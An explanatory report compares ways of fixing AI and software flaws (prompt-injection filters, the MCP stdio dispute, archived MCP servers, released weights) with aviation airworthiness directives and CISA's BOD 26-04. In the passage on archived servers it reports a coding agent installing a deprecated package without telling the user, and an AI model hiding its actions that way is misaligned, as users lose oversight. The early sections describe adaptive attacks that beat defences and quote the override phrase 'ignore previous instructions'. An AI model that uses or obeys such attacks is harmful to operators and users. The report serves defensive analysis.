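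The results don't carry over directly to prompt injection. Anthropic built these filters to catch dangerous subject matter, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, which is recognisable in most contexts. An injected instruction can look harmless, because the same sentence, such as "Forward the invoice to this address", can be a normal request from a colleague or an attack from a stranger.

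Outside tests of other defences were much less encouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting each attack to the defence as a determined attacker would. They beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

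A persistent attacker can get past even a good filter. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Failed attempts leave traces, so the post advises operators to log what the model reads, writes and does to help them notice an attacker who has not yet succeeded.

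A filter is therefore most useful in front of a system that already has few privileges. An operator can accept that some attacks will get past the filter if the assistant can only read public documents, but if it can make payments, the operator needs a limit that works even when the filter fails.

### The Model Context Protocol dispute

A maker may also decide that its product needs no repair. In 2026 OX Security reported a weakness in the toolkits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Anthropic declined to change them. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and maintains the reference toolkits, although the Linux Foundation now oversees the standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

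An MCP server is a small program that gives a model tools, such as file search, and the AI application that uses it is the client. When both are on the same computer, they can communicate through stdio, a method in which the client starts the server. The client gives the toolkit a command such as `python myapp.py`, and the toolkit runs it. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the toolkit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

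This is harmless as long as the developer writes the command. OX found applications that let users supply the command, often through a settings page, so anyone who could reach the page could run any program on the server. Langflow's automatic login let a stranger do this without a password. OX reported that problem to Langflow on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download count is a poor measure of how many systems are at risk, because one organisation may download the same package many times and a program with a fixed command isn't open to this attack.

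OX wanted Anthropic to correct the problem at its source. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, lists four proposals:

1. Replace free-form commands with a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run.
2. Block high-risk programs by default.
3. Make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a program can accept commands from users.
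4. Require marketplaces for MCP servers to verify who published each one.

Anthropic declined all four. According to the blog, it replied that running a command is an explicit part of how stdio works, and that "this design does represent a secure default." It left developers to check what their users enter. After OX's report, Anthropic changed its security policy to advise caution with stdio connectors, but did not change the code.

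A program that starts another program on the same computer already controls it, and a malicious server can do damage as soon as somebody runs it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* therefore warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and makes whoever deploys the server responsible for isolation. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the full command and get explicit approval. It also recommends a sandbox.

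Anthropic has a point, because a function for starting programs has to start programs. OX's own testing also weakens part of its proposal, a list of approved programs in Anthropic's toolkits. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got around this in one step, because `npx`, one of the allowed commands, can itself run other commands. A list in Anthropic's toolkits would have the same gap if it included `npx`, which many MCP servers need.

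The "dangerous mode" switch is the better proposal. A developer would have to notice the risk before accepting it, although the switch wouldn't make unsafe code safe. OX made more than 30 disclosures about this one pattern, and other researchers had reported several cases independently. When so many developers make the same mistake, a warning in the documentation is probably not enough.

But OX overstates how fast the switch would help when it claims that a change in the toolkits would "instantly" protect every project built on them. Each project would have to install the new toolkit and release its own update, which operators would then have to install. Some developers would turn the switch on just to keep their programs working.

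Anthropic's refusal left the work to each application's maintainers. Of the ten products in OX's summary, three had patches, one had added a warning, and OX had reported the flaw to the other six but listed no fix. LiteLLM corrected the flaw in version 1.83.7. DocsGPT is among the three with patches, but OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* mentions a patch only on the official website and lists the latest downloadable version as affected, so DocsGPT's hosted customers were protected before people who ran their own copies.

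Other makers took Anthropic's position. LangChain and NVIDIA declined to change their toolkits, and Cursor replied that users have to approve the relevant change themselves. Some makers said that their products run code inside a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other customers' data, but says an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

If a product has no fix, OX recommends disabling it or keeping user input away from it. Operators can also block access from the internet and run MCP services in a sandbox. These are the same mitigations the table lists for ordinary software, and each operator has to apply them separately.

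The standard has since moved further in the same direction. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision of 28 July 2026 leaves developers to enforce protections that the protocol used to provide. A new policy of giving 12 months' notice before removing features will keep these changes in place until at least mid-2027. The policy helps developers plan, but it also means that removing a feature to repair a flaw could take a year.

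### When nobody will write the patch

Some components no longer have anyone to repair them. Anthropic published a set of example MCP servers and later archived them, so they remain available but get no more updates. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets a model use a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make it run any command on the computer, because the harness (the software that runs the agent) treats this as part of the permission to browse. When Glow Labs reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow Labs had seen no attacks by November 2026.

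The problem is partly in the models. When a developer asks a coding agent to set up a connection to GitHub, the agent may choose an archived package even though GitHub maintains its own. Glow Labs examined sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an archived server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data. The researchers looked only at these sessions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

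Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, considers who could repair this. The owners of the packages could fix the bugs, which he calls the only solution that protects people who keep using the packages. Model developers could retrain their models, but he thinks the cost makes that unlikely. The makers of coding agents could block archived packages, but all of them would have to do it. Security companies could check commands before an agent runs them, which many agents already allow. Glow is a security company and may benefit from this last option, but it is the only option that needs no cooperation from the makers of the packages, models or agents.

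Deleting the packages isn't possible either. According to Help Net Security, an owner can't withdraw a package from npm, the public registry, if it had 300 or more downloads in the previous week, if it has a second owner, or if another public package needs it. The archived GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week. The rule protects programs that would break if a popular package vanished, but it also keeps flawed packages available.

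### Released weights

The main difficulty with released model weights is that removing the download wouldn't affect the copies people already have. Anyone who has downloaded the weight files can run the model offline without contacting the maker, so the maker can't change or disable that copy. Car makers can use registration records to find the owners of a recalled vehicle, but no such register exists for models.

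The maker can't rely on the model's training to refuse requests either. Anyone with the weights can train the model until it stops refusing, and can leave out any filter the maker supplied as a separate program. Sinha and colleagues say that developers cannot mitigate vulnerabilities after releasing a model. That is true of the released copies, but the maker can still influence what their owners do.

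The model's developer can publish corrected weights and an advisory that lists the hashes of the flawed files, so that operators can find renamed copies. It can mark the old version as unsafe on the download page or remove it, and ask companies that host the model to switch to the new one. If retraining will take months, the developer can release a filter or recommend narrower permissions in the meantime.

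All of this depends on the owner of the copy wanting the repair. A company whose assistant obeys hostile e-mails has good reason to install corrected weights. But if the flaw is that the model will help plan a cyberattack, attackers will want to keep the old version, and an advisory might lead more of them to download it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that flaws in open models may need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties. The extra time lets hosting companies and honest operators prepare before the details become public, but it doesn't help with copies that attackers already have. For flaws of this kind, the maker's best chance to prevent harm is before releasing the weights.

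## How do airworthiness directives get a whole fleet repaired?

Aircraft are much easier to trace than copies of a model's weights, because each aircraft has a manufacturer's serial number and an entry in a national register that names its owner. When a type of aircraft turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the aviation authority can list the affected aircraft and send their owners an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these directives in the US, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, and Transport Canada in Canada.

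### When an authority can issue a directive

The US rules are in *Airworthiness Directives* (eCFR), Part 39 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design probably have it or will develop it. Products include aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances such as flight computers. The European rule, 21.A.3B of Regulation 748/2012, sets much the same two-part test.

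The second half of the test excludes damage to a single aircraft. If a baggage truck dents an aircraft's wing, the owner has to repair it, but no other owner needs an order. A screw that the factory failed to tighten is different, because other aircraft from the same production line may have the same fault.

An authority can also act before anything has gone wrong on a particular aircraft type. In November 2026 the FAA banned Airbus A220s from taking off in ground-level freezing fog when visibility is below 150 metres. Engine stalls on A320s, which have engines of a similar design, led to the ban, according to AVweb's *FAA Limits A220 Takeoffs in Low-Visibility Freezing Fog*.

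The authority in the manufacturer's home country usually determines that an aircraft has an unsafe condition, and other countries then issue their own orders for the aircraft on their registers. The FAA followed EASA within a day on the A320's flight-control computers, but took almost six months to follow Transport Canada on Bombardier's network ports.

### Service bulletins

The manufacturer normally finds the cause and sends operators a service bulletin with repair instructions and part numbers. A bulletin is roughly equivalent to a software maker's advisory and patch. Private owners can generally ignore it until an authority makes the work compulsory. Many directives do this by incorporating the bulletin, which makes its instructions legally binding. If the two conflict, the operator must follow the directive.

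Bulletins alone can leave some aircraft unrepaired, even in a small fleet. A supplier told Bombardier, which makes the Global series of business jets, that it had assembled some seat frames without Loctite, an adhesive that stops screws from working loose. A seat belt might therefore fail to hold a passenger, who could not have noticed the fault beforehand. Bombardier issued bulletins in December 2023, and the plan was to monitor the repairs without a directive. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-41* (2025), which covers 42 jets by serial number, explains that monitoring could not ensure that every aircraft was repaired. It makes the repair compulsory within ten months.

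### Public comment and the emergency route

The FAA ordinarily publishes a proposal with a cost estimate, collects comments and then issues the final rule. It followed this procedure in late 2026 with a proposal covering 683 Dassault Falcon business jets in the US. A manufacturing fault may have weakened parts of the landing gear on up to 178 of them, AVweb reports. Replacing the gear completely could cost up to $303,060 per aircraft, although an owner could instead rebuild it with $48,990 of parts. Neither the FAA nor EASA had identified an accident or a failure in service, so there was time to let owners challenge the reasoning and the estimated cost. The comment period ran to 28 December. EASA also consults on its proposals, and one of its drafts gives 14 days after issue as the standard time for a directive to take effect.

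When a danger is urgent, US law lets an agency issue a rule for "good cause" without first taking public comment. The FAA can then send an emergency directive to all known owners, which binds each of them on receipt. The agency later publishes the directive in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to bind everyone else. The FAA takes comments after publication and may amend the directive in response.

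### What a directive requires, and by when

A directive identifies aircraft by model and, if only certain batches have the flaw, by serial number. It describes the work and sets a compliance time, the period in which the operator must do it. The best unit for measuring that period depends on how the danger develops.

| Compliance time | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next flight | The danger is immediate | Flight-control computers on the A320 |
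| Days or months | The risk doesn't depend on how much the aircraft flies | Network ports on Bombardier jets |
| Flight hours | The part loosens or wears during flight | Thrust controls on the A220 |
| Flight cycles (one take-off and landing each) | Each landing adds strain | Landing gear pins on the A220 |

An order that counts use must specify which part's use to count. An earlier A220 order required repeated inspections of the landing gear pins for corrosion. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2024) proposed to replace that order after the count changed from cycles of the whole landing gear to cycles of the smaller assembly that holds the pin. If a mechanic moves an old assembly to a newer landing gear, counting the landing gear's cycles would make the assembly seem younger than it is.

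A directive can require work once or repeatedly for as long as the aircraft flies. FAA (2025) describes an A220 directive that combines repeated checks of a shut-off valve with a single inspection for certain aircraft. A directive may also offer a terminating action, a permanent repair that ends the repeated work. AIN's *FAA Issues AD Final Rule for Bombardier CL-600 Thrust Reversers* (2014) gives an example. Some of this model's thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after landing, had partly opened in flight. The FAA banned their use and required repeated inspections for cracks. Owners could end the inspections by modifying the reversers.

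A directive can limit how pilots use the aircraft while engineers work on a repair, which in software would be called mitigation. The freezing-fog order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2026), requires operators to add the take-off ban to the flight manual but doesn't change any part of the aircraft. AVweb reports that operators have seven days to do this after the order takes effect.

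When a permanent repair becomes available, the authority can replace the first directive with a new one. In 2022 the FAA ordered a warning and an operating limit for the A220 because of a problem in its flight-control software. The maker later corrected the software, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2025) requires operators to install the new version. Moving from mitigation to remediation took almost three years, and the new directive keeps the 2022 limits alongside the software update.

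### Alternative methods and special permits

Owners modify their aircraft, so the instructions in a directive won't fit every aircraft. The directive still applies to a modified aircraft, even if the modification changed the area that the directive covers. If the modification prevents the ordered work, the owner has to ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance. The request has to propose another way to deal with the danger, or show that the modification already removed it.

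Anyone else can also ask for an alternative method or more time. The proposal must provide "an acceptable level of safety". An airline sends its proposal to its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees the airline. The inspector can add comments before passing the proposal to the office that manages the directive. The airline can use the method only after that office's manager has approved it. EASA approves alternatives in a similar way.

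Mechanics don't need approval for every small change. Under the A320 order, for instance, they must either follow any of the manufacturer's steps labeled "required for compliance" exactly or get an alternative approved. They can do the remaining steps by other accepted methods.

An overdue aircraft may also be far from a workshop that can repair it. Some airlines have standing permission to fly it there, and other owners can apply for a special flight permit. The A320 order allowed up to three such flights, without passengers and only on routes that stay close enough to an airport. The FAA can refuse a permit if it decides the flight would be unsafe.

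### Why an overdue aircraft has to stay on the ground

Anyone who operates an aircraft that doesn't meet an applicable directive violates Part 39, and commits a new violation each time they operate it. An owner who can't get a part in time can avoid a violation by keeping the aircraft grounded. EU law forbids anyone to operate an aircraft covered by a directive except as the directive allows, and Canadian law forbids take-off in an aircraft that doesn't comply.

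An aircraft that misses its compliance time can't lawfully carry passengers, so they are protected even when a repair is late. A server usually keeps running after a missed software deadline, with the flaw still open to attackers, unless somebody switches it off.

The FAA can enforce airworthiness directives with fines, or by suspending the certificates that airlines, pilots and mechanics need to work. A federal law cited in a text from GPO, the US government's publisher, also lets the FAA reinspect any civil aircraft at any time. An operator could still fly illegally, but the aircraft's records would make this harder to hide.

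### The maintenance record

Neither the Bombardier order nor the A320 order requires owners to report to the FAA when they finish. The evidence is kept in the aircraft's maintenance records, where section 91.417 of title 14 requires the owner or operator to keep a current list of the directives that apply to the aircraft. The list gives each directive's number, revision date and method of compliance and, for recurring work, the time and date when it is next due. Airlines with their own maintenance programmes keep similar records under a separate rule.

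The owner also has to keep a record of the work itself, including a description of what the mechanic did, the completion date, and the signature and certificate number of the person who approved the aircraft for return to service. That person is usually a licensed mechanic or acts for a certified repair station. A mechanic can lose their licence for a false signature, so the person signing has a strong reason to check the work.

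The list of directives passes to the buyer when the owner sells the aircraft. The owner can discard the signed record of a job after a year, or sooner if later work replaces that job, but a careful owner keeps the record because a buyer will want to see evidence for the list.

A buyer's mechanic uses the aircraft's model and serial number to look up every directive that could apply to the airframe, engines and other equipment, then compares those directives with the owner's list. For the Bombardier ports, the mechanic would check that the list includes AD 2025-14-51 and the method used to comply with it, such as one of Bombardier's bulletins, and could then look at the ports. An inspector makes much the same check at the yearly inspection that most private aircraft need, and the FAA can ask to see the records.

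A signed record can still be wrong. An FAA order for several Airbus models concerns an actuator that adjusts the horizontal tail. Between 2014 and 2024, some Collins Aerospace workshops fitted these actuators with used parts that were older than the release certificates stated. An airline that counted flight hours from those certificates would have replaced the parts too late, even if its own records were perfect. The error affected parts released over ten years, which suggests that checking documents against each other isn't enough to catch this kind of mistake.

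### Network ports on Bombardier jets

Airworthiness directives can address security flaws. Certain Bombardier Global business jets had maintenance network ports without proper locks, so somebody on board could connect equipment without permission. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025) requires owners to install "locking features" within six months.

The US version is the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). It covers 1,313 US aircraft and estimates a cost of $887 for each ($85 for one hour of labour and $802 for parts), or $1,164,631 for the fleet. The actual cost is probably lower, because the order gives owners credit for locks they had already installed under Bombardier's bulletins.

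Regulators took years to require an hour's work. Bombardier issued its first bulletins on 20 July 2022, and Transport Canada issued its directive on 15 January 2025. The FAA sent its own order to known US owners on 10 July 2025, also giving them six months to comply, but didn't publish it in the Federal Register until 17 February 2026. For owners who had not received the 2025 order, the six months began on 4 March 2026. The National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) gives their deadline as 4 September 2026, more than four years after the first bulletins.

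The FAA skipped prior comment because discussing the flaw before operators had complied "would be detrimental to transportation security". The concern is reasonable, since attackers had used Langflow's public advisory within a day. The published order is also much vaguer than that advisory, and doesn't describe where the ports are or what an intruder could do through them. But the FAA also wrote that the risk had to be dealt with immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a six-month compliance time. The best defence of skipping comment is that it at least made the six months start sooner.

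The locks control access to the network but don't change the network itself. For an earlier flaw on the same two models, the FAA went further and required owners to inspect a link between an information system and the cabin entertainment network, and to disconnect it if necessary. The link could have sent pilots misleading navigation data, according to the US Department of Transportation.

### The A320 software order

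In late 2025 the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the surfaces that tilt and turn the aircraft. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". In the worst case, the elevator on the tail could move sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

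The suspect computers were in a configuration called L104. Airbus alerted operators on 28 November 2025, and EASA issued its directive the same day without full consultation. Once the directive took effect, at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, affected aircraft had to return to L103+ before their next flight. For many aircraft this was a software rollback, much like OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took a few hours at most, and mechanics could do it between flights, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed a hardware change instead.

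The FAA also issued its emergency directive on 28 November. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applies to 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 were in a configuration that might need the work. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255 each and $140,250 in total. It had no reliable figure for the cost of parts.

On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still needed the change. If so, more than 98% were done within three days of the alert. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) describes this as faster than expected. The count is Airbus's own, but passengers' safety didn't depend on its accuracy, because no aircraft that needed the change could carry passengers until mechanics had made it.

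It helped a great deal that L103+ already existed, because nobody had to design a new repair while the fleet waited. The A220's flight-control software had no ready fix in 2022, so its operators flew under a temporary limit until engineers had written an update.

EASA also barred operators from reinstalling L104 on a repaired aircraft and from modifying any other aircraft into an affected configuration. Without these bans, a mechanic could have undone a repair months later by fitting a spare computer.

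The emergency order later needed some correction. By 29 November Airbus had revised its alert twice to clarify which configurations were affected. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) superseded the order in July 2026, after public consultation in April. It identifies the computers by part number. For one version, the suspect part is 3945129118 and the acceptable one is 3945129117, so a mechanic who misread the last digit could install the wrong one. The new directive also accepts later computers that Airbus approves, whereas the emergency order named only L103+. Operators had seven more days to update their flight manuals.

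### Eight thrust controls on the A220

In another incident, an A220 crew could not pull the left thrust lever back from a high setting during flight. Investigators traced the problem to a loose cam, a small part inside the cockpit controls whose connection had not been tightened enough during production. If a lever jams at high thrust during a landing or an abandoned take-off, the pilots could lose control.

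Airbus Canada issued a service bulletin in June 2026, and Transport Canada made the work compulsory in October. The FAA issued its own order late in the year, again without taking public comment first. The order applies to about 226 US aircraft, but the FAA has identified only eight assemblies for replacement, according to UA.News' *FAA orders replacement of thrust control assemblies on Airbus A220s*, which relays a report by the aviation site AeroTime. Replacing one takes three hours and costs $255 in labour, so replacing all eight would cost $2,040 plus parts, for which the FAA has no reliable price.

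An order for eight thrust control assemblies can cover 226 aircraft because an airline might move an assembly from one A220 to another. The order therefore bans installation of the suspect assemblies, which it lists by part number and serial number. Most owners only have to check that they don't have one. Assemblies that a workshop has already inspected, repaired and marked under the bulletin are exempt. The next mechanic can confirm the repair from the mark on the part, without relying on paperwork alone.

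Operators have 1,100 flight hours to replace a suspect assembly. An aircraft that flies ten hours a day would reach the limit in 110 days, and one that flies five hours a day would reach it in 220. Both would have had the same amount of use by then, so the cam would be about equally likely to have worked loose. A limit in flight hours would have made little sense for the Bombardier ports, because an intruder can plug into a parked aircraft.

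### What the system depends on

The regulator has to be able to find the owners. The FAA could write to A320 operators on the day of the alert because it had a register of US aircraft. But a register can be out of date, so the FAA addresses emergency directives to "known" owners and publishes them later for the rest.

The aircraft also have to stay close to a design that the authority has approved. Owners need approval for major changes, such as rewriting the flight-control software, so an instruction that works on one A320 will usually work on others in the same configuration. Serial numbers and part numbers identify the exceptions. If every airline altered its own aircraft freely, the FAA would have to judge alternative methods of compliance one by one, and the A320 fleet could not have been repaired in three days.

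The FAA can reasonably leave the proof of a repair with the aircraft because a licensed mechanic signs for the work with a name and certificate number, and can lose the right to work for signing falsely. The FAA doesn't watch the mechanic do the work, such as fitting a lock to a network port. Airlines already employ or hire these mechanics for routine maintenance, so they don't have to find new workers each time an authority issues an order.

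The authority must also be able and willing to ground aircraft. In November 2025 EASA and the FAA accepted cancelled flights and disruption for airlines because an aircraft could have been lost. They have let aircraft with a known flaw fly for months when they judged the danger less immediate. An authority can stop an aircraft from flying without access to its systems, because the airline and the pilots both need the authority's permission to operate.

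## How do binding directives work in US government computing?

US law requires federal agencies to follow security orders from the Department of Homeland Security. CISA, part of that department, issues these orders as binding operational directives (BODs). BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets the current deadlines for removing vulnerabilities, the shortest of which is three days. However, an agency doesn't need permission to keep a server running, so no regulator can ground a server the way the FAA grounds an aircraft.

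### Who gives the orders and who has to follow them

The legal basis for binding operational directives (BODs) is in title 44 of the US Code. Section 3552, reproduced in GovInfo's *Definitions* (2020), defines a BOD as "a compulsory direction to an agency" meant to protect federal information and computer systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. Section 3553 puts the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of developing BODs, and section 3554 requires agencies to comply.

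A binding operational directive (BOD) must follow the security policies of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's director can revise or repeal one that doesn't. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about any BOD that puts NIST's standards into effect, according to Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018).

Binding operational directives (BODs) apply to civilian executive branch agencies. They don't apply to national security systems, or to certain systems that the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the intelligence agencies operate. They also don't apply to Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies. CISA (2026) recommends the approach in BOD 26-04 to any organisation, but can't require organisations outside the civilian executive branch to follow it.

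A binding directive can cover a system that an agency doesn't own. If a contractor runs a chatbot on the agency's behalf and the chatbot handles the agency's information, the agency has to make sure someone fixes the chatbot's vulnerabilities.

### Standing and emergency directives

A BOD normally sets rules that last until CISA revokes them. Section 3553(h) also lets the Secretary issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security. The directive can order the agency to take any lawful action to protect a system. In December 2020, for example, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off affected versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, after attackers hid malicious code in its updates.

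CISA rarely needs an emergency directive for an ordinary software flaw, because it can add the flaw to the KEV catalogue, and a standing binding operational directive (BOD) obliges agencies to act on every new entry. The BOD is like aviation's Part 39, the general rule that makes airworthiness directives binding, and each catalogue entry is like an individual airworthiness directive.

### Earlier directives and the KEV catalogue

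BOD 15-01, issued in May 2015, dealt with critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems. BOD 19-02, issued on 29 April 2019, covered critical and high-severity vulnerabilities that CISA's scans found on those systems. It gave agencies 15 days to fix the critical ones and 30 days to fix the high-severity ones. The ratings came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10.

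Attackers may never exploit a severe flaw, and they often combine several milder ones. CISA's *BOD 22-01* reports that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4% of all vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier. Of those exploited vulnerabilities, attackers had used 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Deadlines based on severity alone therefore made agencies spend time on many flaws that nobody was exploiting, while some exploited flaws had to wait.

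Binding Operational Directive 22-01 created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 3 November 2021. Agencies had two weeks to repair a catalogued flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021, unless CISA set a different date. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update.

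CISA aims to add a flaw to the catalogue within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used it, but it leaves out reports it can't confirm. This caution is reasonable because each entry creates work across the government, though it also makes the catalogue incomplete, as the missing Langflow flaws showed. CISA removes an entry only if the vendor's update causes a bigger problem than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor fixes the update.

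CISA issued no waivers under BOD 22-01, whereas the FAA can approve alternative methods of compliance. An agency that couldn't carry out the required action in time had to take the system off its network, though CISA invited agencies with difficult cases to contact it to discuss mitigations.

Shared components complicate the work because the catalogue lists the component's original maker. If another company has built the component into its own product, the agency has to get the update from that company. PHP, a programming language used on many websites, is a recent example. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* on Tuesday 27 October that PHP flaws could let attackers take over government web servers without a password. An agency might update PHP on its own servers by that Thursday and still have to wait for an appliance maker to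 update the copy of PHP in its product.

### The four questions in BOD 26-04

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) revokes BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 but keeps the catalogue. CISA says it made the change partly because attackers who use AI may need less time to turn a newly published patch into an attack. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* also links the directive to an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before.

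CVSS scores no longer determine the deadline, as DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, point out. An agency now answers four questions:

1. **Public exposure:** can strangers or other untrusted people reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
2. **KEV status:** is the vulnerability in the catalogue?
3. **Exploit automation:** can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets and preparing the attack to delivering and triggering it?
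4. **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total or only partial control of the vulnerable software?

A flaw that reliably reveals login details counts as total control, while one that only lets an attacker crash a service counts as partial control. If any of an agency's tools shows that a system is publicly exposed, the agency has to treat it as exposed, even if another tool shows otherwise.

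CISA answers the questions about the vulnerability, but exposure depends on where each agency has put the system, so two servers with the same flaw can have different deadlines. Because exposure matters, agencies usually get more time to fix flaws inside their networks. CISA's reason, quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), is that intruders already inside usually rely on weak settings and valid passwords, which patches don't correct.

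The table gives the deadline for every combination of answers. It condenses the 16 rows in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre that maintains the underlying method.

| System and KEV status | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
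| Exposed, in KEV | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Not exposed, in KEV | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not in KEV | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. All other limits are in calendar days, so weekends count.

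A flaw that meets any three of the four criteria gets a three-day deadline, though news reports often illustrate the limit with one that meets all four. A flaw can therefore get this deadline before anyone has seen an attack, but such cases may be rare. According to CyberScoop, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that at one large agency 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA hasn't named the agency, and another with more public websites could have a very different share.

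### When the clock starts

The remediation period starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency finds it on a system and updates its reporting dashboard, whichever comes first. If an agency discovers a forgotten server a month after CISA listed a flaw that affects it, the deadline has already passed, so agencies have a good reason to keep their inventories current.

For flaws outside the catalogue, the period for fixing them starts only when the agency finds them. An agency could delay its deadlines by searching less often, but another directive, BOD 23-01, limits this by requiring regular scans.

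Deadlines can also change as the answers change. If a flaw on an exposed system has a 60-day limit and CISA adds it to the catalogue on day 20, the limit becomes 14 days. The directive's text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, doesn't specify whether the 14 days start when the flaw is listed. They presumably do, since otherwise the agency would already be late.

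### Two AI components

In the first of two invented cases, an agency has a public chatbot built on an agent framework, and a flaw in the framework lets strangers run any program on the server. A script can find and attack such servers automatically. In the second, the same agency has an internal inference server that staff use to summarise documents. A flaw there lets a logged-in user read fragments of other people's requests, but the attack takes careful manual work.

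| Case | Exposed | In KEV | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no known attacks | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Chatbot, taken off the internet | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Chatbot, online when CISA lists the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Chatbot, taken off the internet after listing | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
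| Inference server as described | No | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade |
| Inference server, opened to the internet | Yes | No | No | Partial | 60 days |
| Inference server, opened and then listed | Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |

The directive accepts disconnection from the internet as a mitigation that can extend a deadline. For the chatbot, this works only until the flaw is listed in the catalogue. After that, an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control has the same deadline on an internal network as on a public one.

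The directive's wording complicates this result. It generally defines remediation as eliminating the flaw by patching it, shutting down the system or taking some other action. But where the table requires forensic triage, it requires "remediation or mitigation action" within three days. The agency could argue that it met the deadline by disconnecting the chatbot and completing the triage, and the directive sets no separate date for removing the flaw.

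Agencies also need the answers for each vulnerability, and the directive states that CISA publishes them for every CVE identifier, mainly through its Vulnrichment programme. But VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of CVEs had these data, so agencies had to judge automation and impact themselves for the rest. If the chatbot's flaw were not in the catalogue and nobody had published an answer on automation, the agency would have to choose between a 3-day and a 14-day deadline.

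Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, reports that NIST has promised to help by adding the data to its National Vulnerability Database from 17 June 2026. Carpenter, who works for a security vendor, sees a larger problem in the tools agencies use to find and rank flaws, because few if any commercial products supported this way of setting deadlines when the directive came out.

### Forensic triage

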